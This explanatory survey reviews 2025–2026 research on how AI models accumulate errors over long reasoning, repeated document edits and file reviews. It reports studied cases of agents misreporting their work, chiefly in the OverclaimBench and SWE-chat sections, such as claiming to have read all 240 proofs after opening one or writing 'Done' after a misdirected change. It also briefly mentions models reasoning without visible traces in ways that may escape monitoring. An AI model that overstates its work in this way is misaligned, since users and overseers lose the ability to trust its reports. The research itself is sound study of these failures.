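### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task that separates planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

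All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half its runs, which implies an average accuracy of about 95% per step. Models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of these, but they struggled when they also had to keep a running total.

The researchers also scored each turn on its own, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This score fell over successive turns, so the models were making new errors more often. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, which is an effect of length. It fell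 further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 showed almost no effect of length over 100 turns, but were still vulnerable to self-conditioning.

Thinking, or writing a reasoning trace before each answer, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their traces didn't refer back to those answers. But a model can disregard its old total only if it still has the material to work out a new one, which compaction may have removed. Thinking doesn't always protect against misleading replies either, since the two reasoning models in Laban's study of conversations did no better than the other models.

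Thinking also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps.

These models are old by late 2026, and nobody seems to have published the same experiment on the current leading models. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran a related one on the small model Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. The model processed and numbered a series of records, and made no counting errors in 8,000 steps when its history was not altered. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model continued counting from the wrong number. Each number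 was still one higher than the last, so comparing neighbouring lines would not have revealed the error. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in every run.

Newer models also carry errors forward in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests them on long data analyses, attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to problems specific to long tasks. In the largest group of these failures, a step was correct in itself but relied on a wrong earlier result.

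In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each event has to set off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step scenes was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The drop was much smaller when the same model ran in the Codex harness. The longer scenes may have been harder in other ways, but that wouldn't explain why the drop was smaller in Codex.

### Whether models catch their mistakes

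Researchers can test error correction by planting a false step in a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses. If the false step is that the Golgi apparatus produces a cell's energy, for example, the model may ignore it and carry on correctly, point out that mitochondria do this, or accept it and give the wrong answer.

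A single trace can contain both repaired and unrepaired errors. In a case study in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a participant used special software to inspect a 97-step trace. Some errors had spread to later steps, while others led only to expressions of doubt and attempts at repair.

Models are not very dependable at finding their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. The more accurate model's errors may have been harder to spot.

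Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their running total at every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Removing the older turns worked better, which is possible in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs. *LEAD* (2026) finds that splitting a long task into isolated steps improves reliability more than shortening the context does.

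### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to correct errors and to make new ones. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes a model's answers worse.

Some of the tasks were trivial. In one set, models had to say how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange had, but the prompts also included irrelevant statistics or computer code. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with mathematical distractions and about 80% with code. In its reasoning traces, the model kept returning to the irrelevant details, sometimes after it had already considered the simple answer.

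Other prompts resembled famous puzzles. One gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question was how many rooms there were. Models tried to apply the mathematics of the birthday paradox. OpenAI's o3 did better when Gema and colleagues added more distractions, apparently because these made the puzzle harder to recognise.

A third task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but the longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the less its predictions depended on study time and the more they depended on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of students with their grades largely corrected this. In the lawyer's case, the model may similarly give more weight to a plausible but irrelevant clause the longer it reasons, and the resulting explanation may sound more thorough.

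Gema and colleagues had to build these tasks because longer reasoning didn't cause the same harm on standard arithmetic tests. The results also differed between models. On the fruit question with computer code, o3 improved when they asked it to reason for longer, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy didn't change significantly.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated part of the study by collecting five answers to each question and ranking them by length. Without distractions, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on two tests and higher accuracy on two others. With misleading passages added, it was associated with lower accuracy on all four.

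### Why long traces go with wrong answers

Simply comparing the accuracy of short and long traces is misleading because models write more about harder problems. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), models chose between options at a turning point in a long task. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned longest about the questions they got wrong most often. But on the same questions, moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and Luna's by +2.2. The longer reasoning reflected the difficulty of the questions and did no measurable harm.

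Comparing several answers to the same question controls for question difficulty. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this for science questions and software repairs, splitting each question's answers into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent. A larger share of them came from variation between runs rather than from a tendency to give the same wrong answer. A user who asks again may therefore get a different answer, which is a sign that the answers may be unreliable.

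Even this comparison can't show that length causes errors. A model that makes a mistake early may write more while trying to correct it, in which case the error causes the length. This could help explain why, in Gema's study, longer answers to logic puzzles were consistently less accurate when models had no set reasoning budget, while the pattern was much more mixed when the researchers set one. Gema and colleagues instead suggest that a set budget may discourage aimless exploration.

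Changing the reasoning budget while keeping the question fixed gives better evidence, because the researcher decides which attempts get more reasoning. But a model may not use the budget it gets, and a longer run is more likely to hit a time or step limit. Planting an error shows only what happens after that particular mistake. Neither method works if the researcher only sorts finished traces by length.

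### What current models gain

On problems whose answers a computer can check, more reasoning has brought very large gains. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many logic puzzles at its highest reasoning setting as it did with no reasoning. At that setting, 35% of requests failed before returning an answer, which a user would notice. In the maze test of *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes with no reasoning, 92 with low effort and 96 with medium effort. The Claude models in the test solved only 2 to 6 mazes at any setting.

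Checkable answers help because developers can reward a model for getting them right during training, and because the model can often test a candidate solution before giving it. For example, it can test a puzzle grid against the clues, but the lawyer's total has no such built-in check.

On agent tasks, the gains are smaller and less regular. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents on computer tasks that involve conflicts with other agents, and *Reveree* (2026) tests them on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The table shows how scores in these two papers and *The Tasteful Agent* change from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting on the same tasks.

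| Task | Model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use with conflicts | Claude Sonnet 5 | +7.0 |
| Computer use with conflicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.7 |
| Computer use with conflicts | Claude Opus 5 | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Computer use with conflicts | GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Choices in long tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.2 |
| Choices in long tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna | +2.2 |
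| Reverse engineering | Claude Opus | −6.9 |

The fall in reverse engineering scores is weak evidence that more effort does harm. Opus scored 0.517, 0.483 and 0.448 as effort rose. These scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so each drop may have been a single task. Two OpenAI models in the same test did worse at medium effort but best at the highest setting.

In contrast, *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, found that the scores of Claude 5.5 models rose steeply with more reasoning, while those of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The researchers registered their plan before running the main test, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Current models therefore seem to make better use of long reasoning than those Gema and colleagues tested, though none of these studies repeats the original tasks on current models.

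The best amount of reasoning also depends on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked answers that changed as the token budget grew, and found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. The lawyer can't know in advance whether a question is easy or hard, and will usually see only the final answer.

### What the reader sees of the chain

The lawyer could check a complete trace, but many products hide it or show only a summary. A summary such as "found the fees and added them up" would be just as true if the trace had the wrong fee for contract 30. Gema and colleagues also had no access to o3-mini's traces, so they couldn't investigate why it did worse with more reasoning on one of their safety tests.

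Some of the reasoning may leave no trace. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that would take the student 6 minutes.

Even when the whole trace is available, few users are likely to read it, since they used the model to save themselves work. Those who read only parts of it can miss the error. The participant who inspected the 97-step trace saw that calculation steps contained the most errors, but concentrated on the plans, results and answers because these seemed more informative. The participant also had software that marked the suspect steps, which an ordinary user would not have had.

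A model's answer gives little warning that its reasoning is wrong. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found that models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on average when their reasoning was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. A classifier that used only the surface of the text to tell the two apart scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used the model's internal activity scored 0.95. The lawyer has only the text, so can't use this internal signal as a warning. Yuan and colleagues had access to the signal but couldn't use it to correct the reasoning.

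## Repeated editing of one document

Errors can also build up in a file that a model edits repeatedly. Suppose the lawyer has an assistant update a schedule of supplier contracts every week. Each update starts from the version the model wrote the week before. If the model changes a notice period by mistake in March, the wrong period will still be there in June, and it will look like all the others.

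In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how fast this kind of damage accumulates. They ran their test, DELEGATE-52, on 19 models. It covers 52 professional fields, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and music notation. All three researchers work at Microsoft, and Laban and Neville also worked on the studies of split-up instructions and changing requests described earlier.

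### Edits that undo each other

Scoring an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided writing one for each of the 2,125 editing tasks in DELEGATE-52 by pairing each edit with another that reverses it. For example, one edit splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by expense category, and the reverse edit merges the files into one, in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger.

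If *s* is the original and *M*(*d*, *x*) is the document the model produces from document *d* and instruction *x*, a perfect model satisfies

***M*(*M*(*s*, split by category), merge in date order) = *s***

Each of these round trips should return the original document, so the researchers could run ten in a row, or 20 edits. Other edits to the ledger included converting the amounts to euros and the file to a different accounting format. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some pairs came up twice.

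Every edit took place in a new session, so old replies and compaction can't have caused the damage. In the main experiment the model had no tools and had to write out the whole document each time, including lines it didn't need to change. The documents were short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, but the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files it didn't need.

Software scored the result by splitting each document into its parts and comparing them with those of the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each counted for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms did not lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowered it a lot.

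Laban and colleagues also tried using GPT 5.4 as the judge. When the two versions were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the software's scores. Model judges tended to overrate damaged documents because the documents still looked like the originals. The lawyer could get the same false reassurance by asking a model whether two versions of the schedule match.

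### Scores after twenty edits

The table shows the results for six of the models. A score of 100 means the document came back intact. A critical failure is a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure | Share of loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
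| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% | 87% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% | 93% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

The three best models lost an average of 25 points over 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50 points. In a longer run, GPT 5.4's score was still falling after 100 edits, when it was 58.7.

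The abstract describes the 25 points as 25% of the document's content, which is slightly imprecise. Under the scoring rules, a document missing a quarter of its blocks must score 75 or lower, so a score of 75 can mean that less than a quarter is missing.

Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost intact. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. In a separate analysis of GPT 5.2, repetitive and heavily structured files degraded somewhat less than prose. Programmers may therefore form a better impression of these tools than is justified for work such as editing legal contracts.

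Longer documents scored lower, and the gap widened as the edits accumulated. The researchers took list-like documents from five fields, cut them to six sizes and gave GPT 5.4 the same edits at each size. After two edits, the 1,000-token versions scored 97.3 and the 10,000-token versions, which are only about 15 pages long, scored 90.1. After 20 edits, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9, so the gap had grown from 7 points to 32. This test included no irrelevant files. In another comparison, adding such files lowered final scores by 3 to 8 points.

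### Why early checks reveal little

GPT 5.4 lost 28.5 points over 20 edits, an average of about 1.4 points per edit, but the loss was uneven. Models completed some round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These critical failures account for at least 80% of the loss in every model. The stronger models did better mainly because these failures came later and less often.

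Suppose a user checks each of the first six edits, finds no serious damage, and stops checking. With GPT 5.4, 30.1% of runs had a critical failure within six edits and 55.2% had one within 20. Among the runs that were clean after six, the share that failed later is

**(55.2 − 30.1) / (100 − 30.1) = 36%**

Critical failures occurred in 48% of runs within the first 14 edits. After six clean edits, the risk over the next 14 is about 36%. That reduction is useful, but hardly enough to justify letting the model edit the document without checking its work.

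Even this reduction may not hold for a new kind of edit. When GPT 5.4 repeated a single pair of edits ten times, its final score averaged 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the pairs varied. Six successful updates to the lawyer's schedule are weak evidence that the model can reorganise it by country correctly.

A short trial is also a poor way to choose a model. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after two edits but almost 16 points apart after 20.

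### Missing entries and wrong entries

A document can lose points because entries have disappeared or because the entries that remain are wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting entries. If the original has *n* entries, the edited version has *m*, and the score is *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, then

**deletion = 1 − min(*m* / *n*, 1)**

**corruption = min(*m* / *n*, 1) − *s***

If the lawyer's schedule shrinks from 100 contracts to 95 and scores 0.75, deletion accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for 0.20.

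In the 38 fields where such a count made sense, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting can miss a deletion, because a made-up entry that replaces a lost one leaves the count unchanged. When the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type, deletion's share of failures ranged from 28% for Opus 4.6 to 43% for GPT 4o. Deletion's share was lower for the stronger models under both methods, but the difference was smaller when failures were labelled.

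Corruption is harder to spot than deletion. Someone who knows the schedule may notice that it has gone from six pages to four. If the model swaps the notice periods of two suppliers, the page count, layout and list of suppliers stay the same, and both periods are plausible. So a better model may do less damage overall, but with a larger share of it that a quick look would miss. Laban and colleagues describe the corruption as silent, but they didn't test whether readers notice it or whether the models ever mention it.

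### Edits that nobody reverses

Most of the experiment's individual steps resemble real work. Merging files and converting currencies, for example, are ordinary requests. People rarely split a ledger into categories only to merge it again, but the experiment includes the reversal to make the result measurable.

The scores don't separate damage done by the first edit from damage done by the second. A poor first edit can also score well if it is easy to undo, and GPT 5.4, acting as judge, found that models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six. The scores may therefore overstate how well the models edit. On the other hand, Laban and colleagues chose edits that transform a document, and twenty of those damage it much more than twenty small corrections would, so the 25% figure does not predict the damage from occasional small edits, such as a lawyer changing one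 row a week.

Tests that don't reverse the edits find related problems. *EditPropBench* (2026) changes a fact in a scientific manuscript and checks whether the model also updates the statements that depend on it. The best of five systems missed about 30% of the harder cases, where the dependence was implicit. In the lawyer's case, a model might change a notice period from thirty days to ninety but leave "a month's notice" in a later clause. A round-trip test is poorly suited to detecting this kind of error, where the model leaves text unchanged that it should have updated.

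Models also change things they should leave alone. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) finds that they often rewrite more of a program than fixing a bug requires, even when the repaired program passes its tests. Explicitly asking for a minimal edit helps. *WordEval* (2026), which tests eight agent systems on Word files, reports that even the strongest system scores lower when a task combines several edits. These tests don't give a rate of loss that can be compared with DELEGATE-52's, but they make it unlikely that DELEGATE-52's results come only from the reversals.

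### Better harnesses and newer models

When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools, final scores fell by an average of 6 points. GPT 5.4 went from 71.5 to 68.3. Tools should have reduced the damage, because an agent can use them to change one line of a file without rewriting the rest. The agents could also ignore the irrelevant files, and they opened only about a fifth of them or fewer.

Simon Willison, the developer who reproduced Summer Yue's posts, objected to the paper's choice of tools in the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. The models could read, write or delete whole files and run Python, but they had no command for replacing a piece of text. Willison argued that writing the whole file is the same risky procedure with an extra step. The usage figures partly support this. GPT 5.4 edited by running code in 45% of tasks but wrote the files out directly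 in 49%, and GPT 4.1 used code alone in only 10%.

The objection weakens the finding about tools more than the finding about models. A replacement command works well for changing one notice period, but sorting a ledger by category requires a decision about every entry. Another developer in the Hacker News thread doubted that replacing text is more accurate than rewriting a whole file. Others pointed out that most people use an ordinary chat product and have never chosen a harness.

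After the paper drew attention, the researchers published clarifications in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They call DELEGATE-52 a stress test with little human checking between steps, and say their simple harness doesn't represent production systems. They give the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%, which matches the range for the five best models in the paper. They say production systems can reduce the damage through "verification loops, orchestration, and domain-specific tooling", but offer no measurements.

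*DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on document tasks, found that the choice of harness strongly affected the results. Even the best combination of model and harness was far from fully reliable, and the main difficulty was keeping track of the document's state over many steps.

The evidence on verification loops is mixed. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) added an automatic checker, Jev, to agents that edit spreadsheets. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 60% to 66%, but the other five models did worse, and GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 88% to 81%. In one case the checker flagged cells that were meant to be blank, and the agent filled them with the word "Keep".

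A checker that is always right would avoid that mistake, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows roughly what it could achieve. Coding agents worked through chains of requests, and after an error they hadn't noticed, a hidden grader reported only that verification had failed. One round of repairs fixed a third to a half of the errors, and later requests then went as well as if the error had never happened. But the repairs also raised by 3 to 9 points the rate at which working features broke. With GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, more than 40% of the errors remained after eight rounds. The grader also had access to the correct result, which a product editing the lawyer's schedule usually wouldn't have.

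*RevGuard* (2026) instead has the harness limit in advance what an edit may change. In its example, an agent reads a paper to change the title, a co-author revises a section, and the agent then saves its older copy of the whole file with the new title. The title is right and the file has no errors, but the co-author's revision is gone. A harness that lets the agent change only the title, and only if the file is still the version it read, can block that save without judging the quality of the text.

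Newer models probably lose less. Laban and colleagues tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 released 16 months apart, and the final score was 14.7 for the older model and 71.5 for the newer one. Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for the leading models of late 2026, or for any model running in a full commercial harness. GPT-6.1 Sol's 88% on spreadsheets, without the checker, is for single tasks. At that rate, it would complete 20 independent edits to one file without an error about 8% of the time.

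## What models say about what they read

The lawyer could ask the model whether it read the whole file. The reliability of the reply depends on how much the model can detect about its own reading and whether it reports what it detects.

### Records of reading

An agent that opens files with tools has a record of what it opened, because its tool calls and their results stay in the context window until compaction removes them. If it has opened 60 of 100 contracts, it can compare those 60 with the list of files in the folder and report that 40 are left.

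A chat model that receives the whole file as text has no record of how much weight it gave each page. When it tells a lawyer "I read all 300 pages", that may be true of the text it received, but the lawyer still can't know which parts it used. The model's internal activity may contain a better signal. Yuan and colleagues found one for wrong reasoning, but the models' stated confidence barely reflected it.

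If the harness cut the file and left no note, the model can only infer the cut from the text, for example from a table of contents that lists an annex it never received. Models have been surprisingly bad at a much easier version of this task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and sets of code changes. The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have solved the task.

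Fu and colleagues scored the models with F1, which reaches 100 only if a model lists every missing line and no others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. No model scored above 40 on code changes. Inserted lines were far easier to find. When the researchers added text from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested this way scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code changes.

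Their explanation is that the attention mechanism can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no token to attend to. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also makes it easier to line up the two versions. Either way, the improvement is a good reason for a harness to mark where it cuts a file.

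Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so one lost clause may be harder to detect than a lost chapter. The lawyer's model would also have no original to compare the shortened file with. But all the models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

### Five reviews that agents could have finished

An agent with a record of its reading should find it easier to report accurately what it read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a test suite called OverclaimBench to check whether agents do report this accurately. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief.

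| Task | Files to review | Tokens in the folder | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Sign-off on mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
| Work plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

Every folder fits in the context window of all eight commercial models in the study, and the largest folder takes up 76% of the smallest of those windows. The commercial models ran in their vendors' coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open models ran in Claude Code. The study had 1,140 runs in total, with 20 attempts by each model at each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code.

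Smyth and colleagues measured coverage from the transcripts with a very lenient rule. A file counted as touched if one line unique to it had entered the context of the agent or one of its subagents, even in a list of search results. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

Each agent had instructions to report how it had scoped its review. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had disclosed the gap. The researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had explicitly claimed a complete review or had only failed to mention the gap.

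In 774 runs, or 68%, the agent left at least one file untouched. It claimed the review was complete in 409 of these, did not disclose the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. So 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, which is 55% of all runs. The table shows how many runs of each model fell into each group, out of 40 for Gemini and 100 for every other model.

| Model | Incomplete | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap undisclosed | Admitted the gap |
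|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 |
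| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

Claude Opus 5 was the most forthcoming, but it still misled the user in 59% of its incomplete reviews. Grok 4.6 rarely made an outright false claim and usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely than less capable ones to disclose an incomplete review.

In one run of the proof task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of the 240 proofs, wrote that it had read all 240 in full, and found none of the defects. Other agents made true but misleading statements. In a release check, GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't put its contents in the model's context. Similarly, a lawyer whose agent reports "I indexed all 100 contracts" could easily think it had read them.

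One of Claude Opus 5's reports on the proofs was much better. It listed how many proofs the agent had read line by line in each subfolder, 74 of the 240 in total, and described the 113 unread proofs in one subfolder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". The agent found two of the three defects. The review was still incomplete, but a user could send a second reader straight to the unread proofs.

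### What the false claims hid

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 42.0% for agents that skipped files without disclosing it and 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The paper's discussion treats the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, 1.8, as the relative chance of missing at least one defect, but the rates are shares of individual defects.

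The comparison is rough because the groups had different mixes of tasks. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because many of these runs came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The false claim itself doesn't cause the misses, but it does harm by giving the user no reason to look again.

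Even agents that had touched every file missed almost a third of the defects. In a follow-up, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, and some runs approved it. In their reports, the agents restated the faulty step correctly, as though the proof contained the standard argument, and claimed to have checked the proof line by line. Similarly, a model might paraphrase a contract's unusual notice clause as the standard one. A check of coverage would miss the error because the transcript would show that the model had opened the contract.

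### Reviews split among subagents

Smyth and colleagues ran the three Claude and three GPT models another 1,200 times. In half the runs they told the agent to use subagents for substantive parts of the review, and in the other half they forbade subagents. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 87% to 97%, and the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%.

The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of these that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. Agents less often claimed explicitly that a review was complete, but more often failed to mention that it was incomplete. One possible reason is that the main agent can't see which files its subagents skipped.

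The paper concludes that subagents don't improve honesty. This holds for incomplete reviews, but a user doesn't know in advance which reviews will be incomplete. Across all 600 runs, the share that were misleading fell from 46% to 31% with subagents, simply because more agents finished the work.

### How far the rates apply

These rates come from only five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues deliberately made demanding by using large nested folders and defects that a keyword search wouldn't reveal. Simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the results don't imply that 55% of everyday agent reports are misleading. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

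An agent doesn't always need to read every file. Searching 120 data tables for known security problems may be enough, but a user can judge that only if the agent describes what it did.

### Reports from real programming work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. The researchers sampled 435 work reports and compared the claims in each with the earlier conversation and tool records. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or went beyond what the records supported. Fifty-seven of those reports had three or more such claims.

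This category is broader than overclaiming because it includes wrong explanations of bugs, so the figure isn't comparable with the 55% from OverclaimBench. The figure may also be too low, because Yang and colleagues couldn't settle some of the claims. The programmers were early adopters who had chosen to publish their logs, so other users' experiences may differ.

Yang and colleagues classified another 339 claims to find out what kinds go wrong. Users had challenged these claims, and agents had then admitted they were wrong or corrected them. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because some claims fit several types.

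| Type of unfaithful claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

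Many of these claims accompanied real work. The agent in the first example had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before writing "Done". A programmer who reran the tests would have seen them pass, even though the changes had never reached their destination. The selection favours mistakes that users noticed and cared about, so the shares may differ for unnoticed mistakes.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were 3 turns and 5.6 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% of messages in other sessions. These figures don't include the harm from false claims that nobody catches, such as a claim that a security fix is in place when it is missing.

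Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the session's records. They tested it on 2,356 claims that their annotators had been able to settle. FaithDetector flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they instead asked GPT-6 Astra directly whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. On macro-F1, which averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the direct question scored 80.42%.

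FaithDetector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, and its score may be too high because the same team annotated the claims and designed the detector. Automatic checking did much worse in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which tried five model judges with five kinds of prompt on customer-service tasks. None scored above 0.65 at separating true successes from false ones, where 0.5 is chance. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap in scores doesn't show why FaithDetector works. FaithDetector also needs a record to check claims against, which exists for the files an agent opened but not for how page 140 of a document influenced its answer.

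### Search that stops too soon

An agent can also mislead by treating an unfinished search as finished. Suppose the lawyer asks which supplier is based in Germany, allows termination on thirty days' notice and caps its liability. The agent finds a German supplier with a thirty-day clause and names it without checking for a liability cap.

In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this "illusory completion". They gave search agents 215 questions, each with at least three independent conditions. Another model tracked whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent treated it as met in its reasoning. They called an answer "underverified" if the agent stopped while any condition lacked support.

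The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 57% of the questions correctly, but 52% of its answers were underverified. It answered 19% of the questions correctly without verifying every condition. A user who checks only whether answers are right would count these as successes and trust the agent's checking too much.

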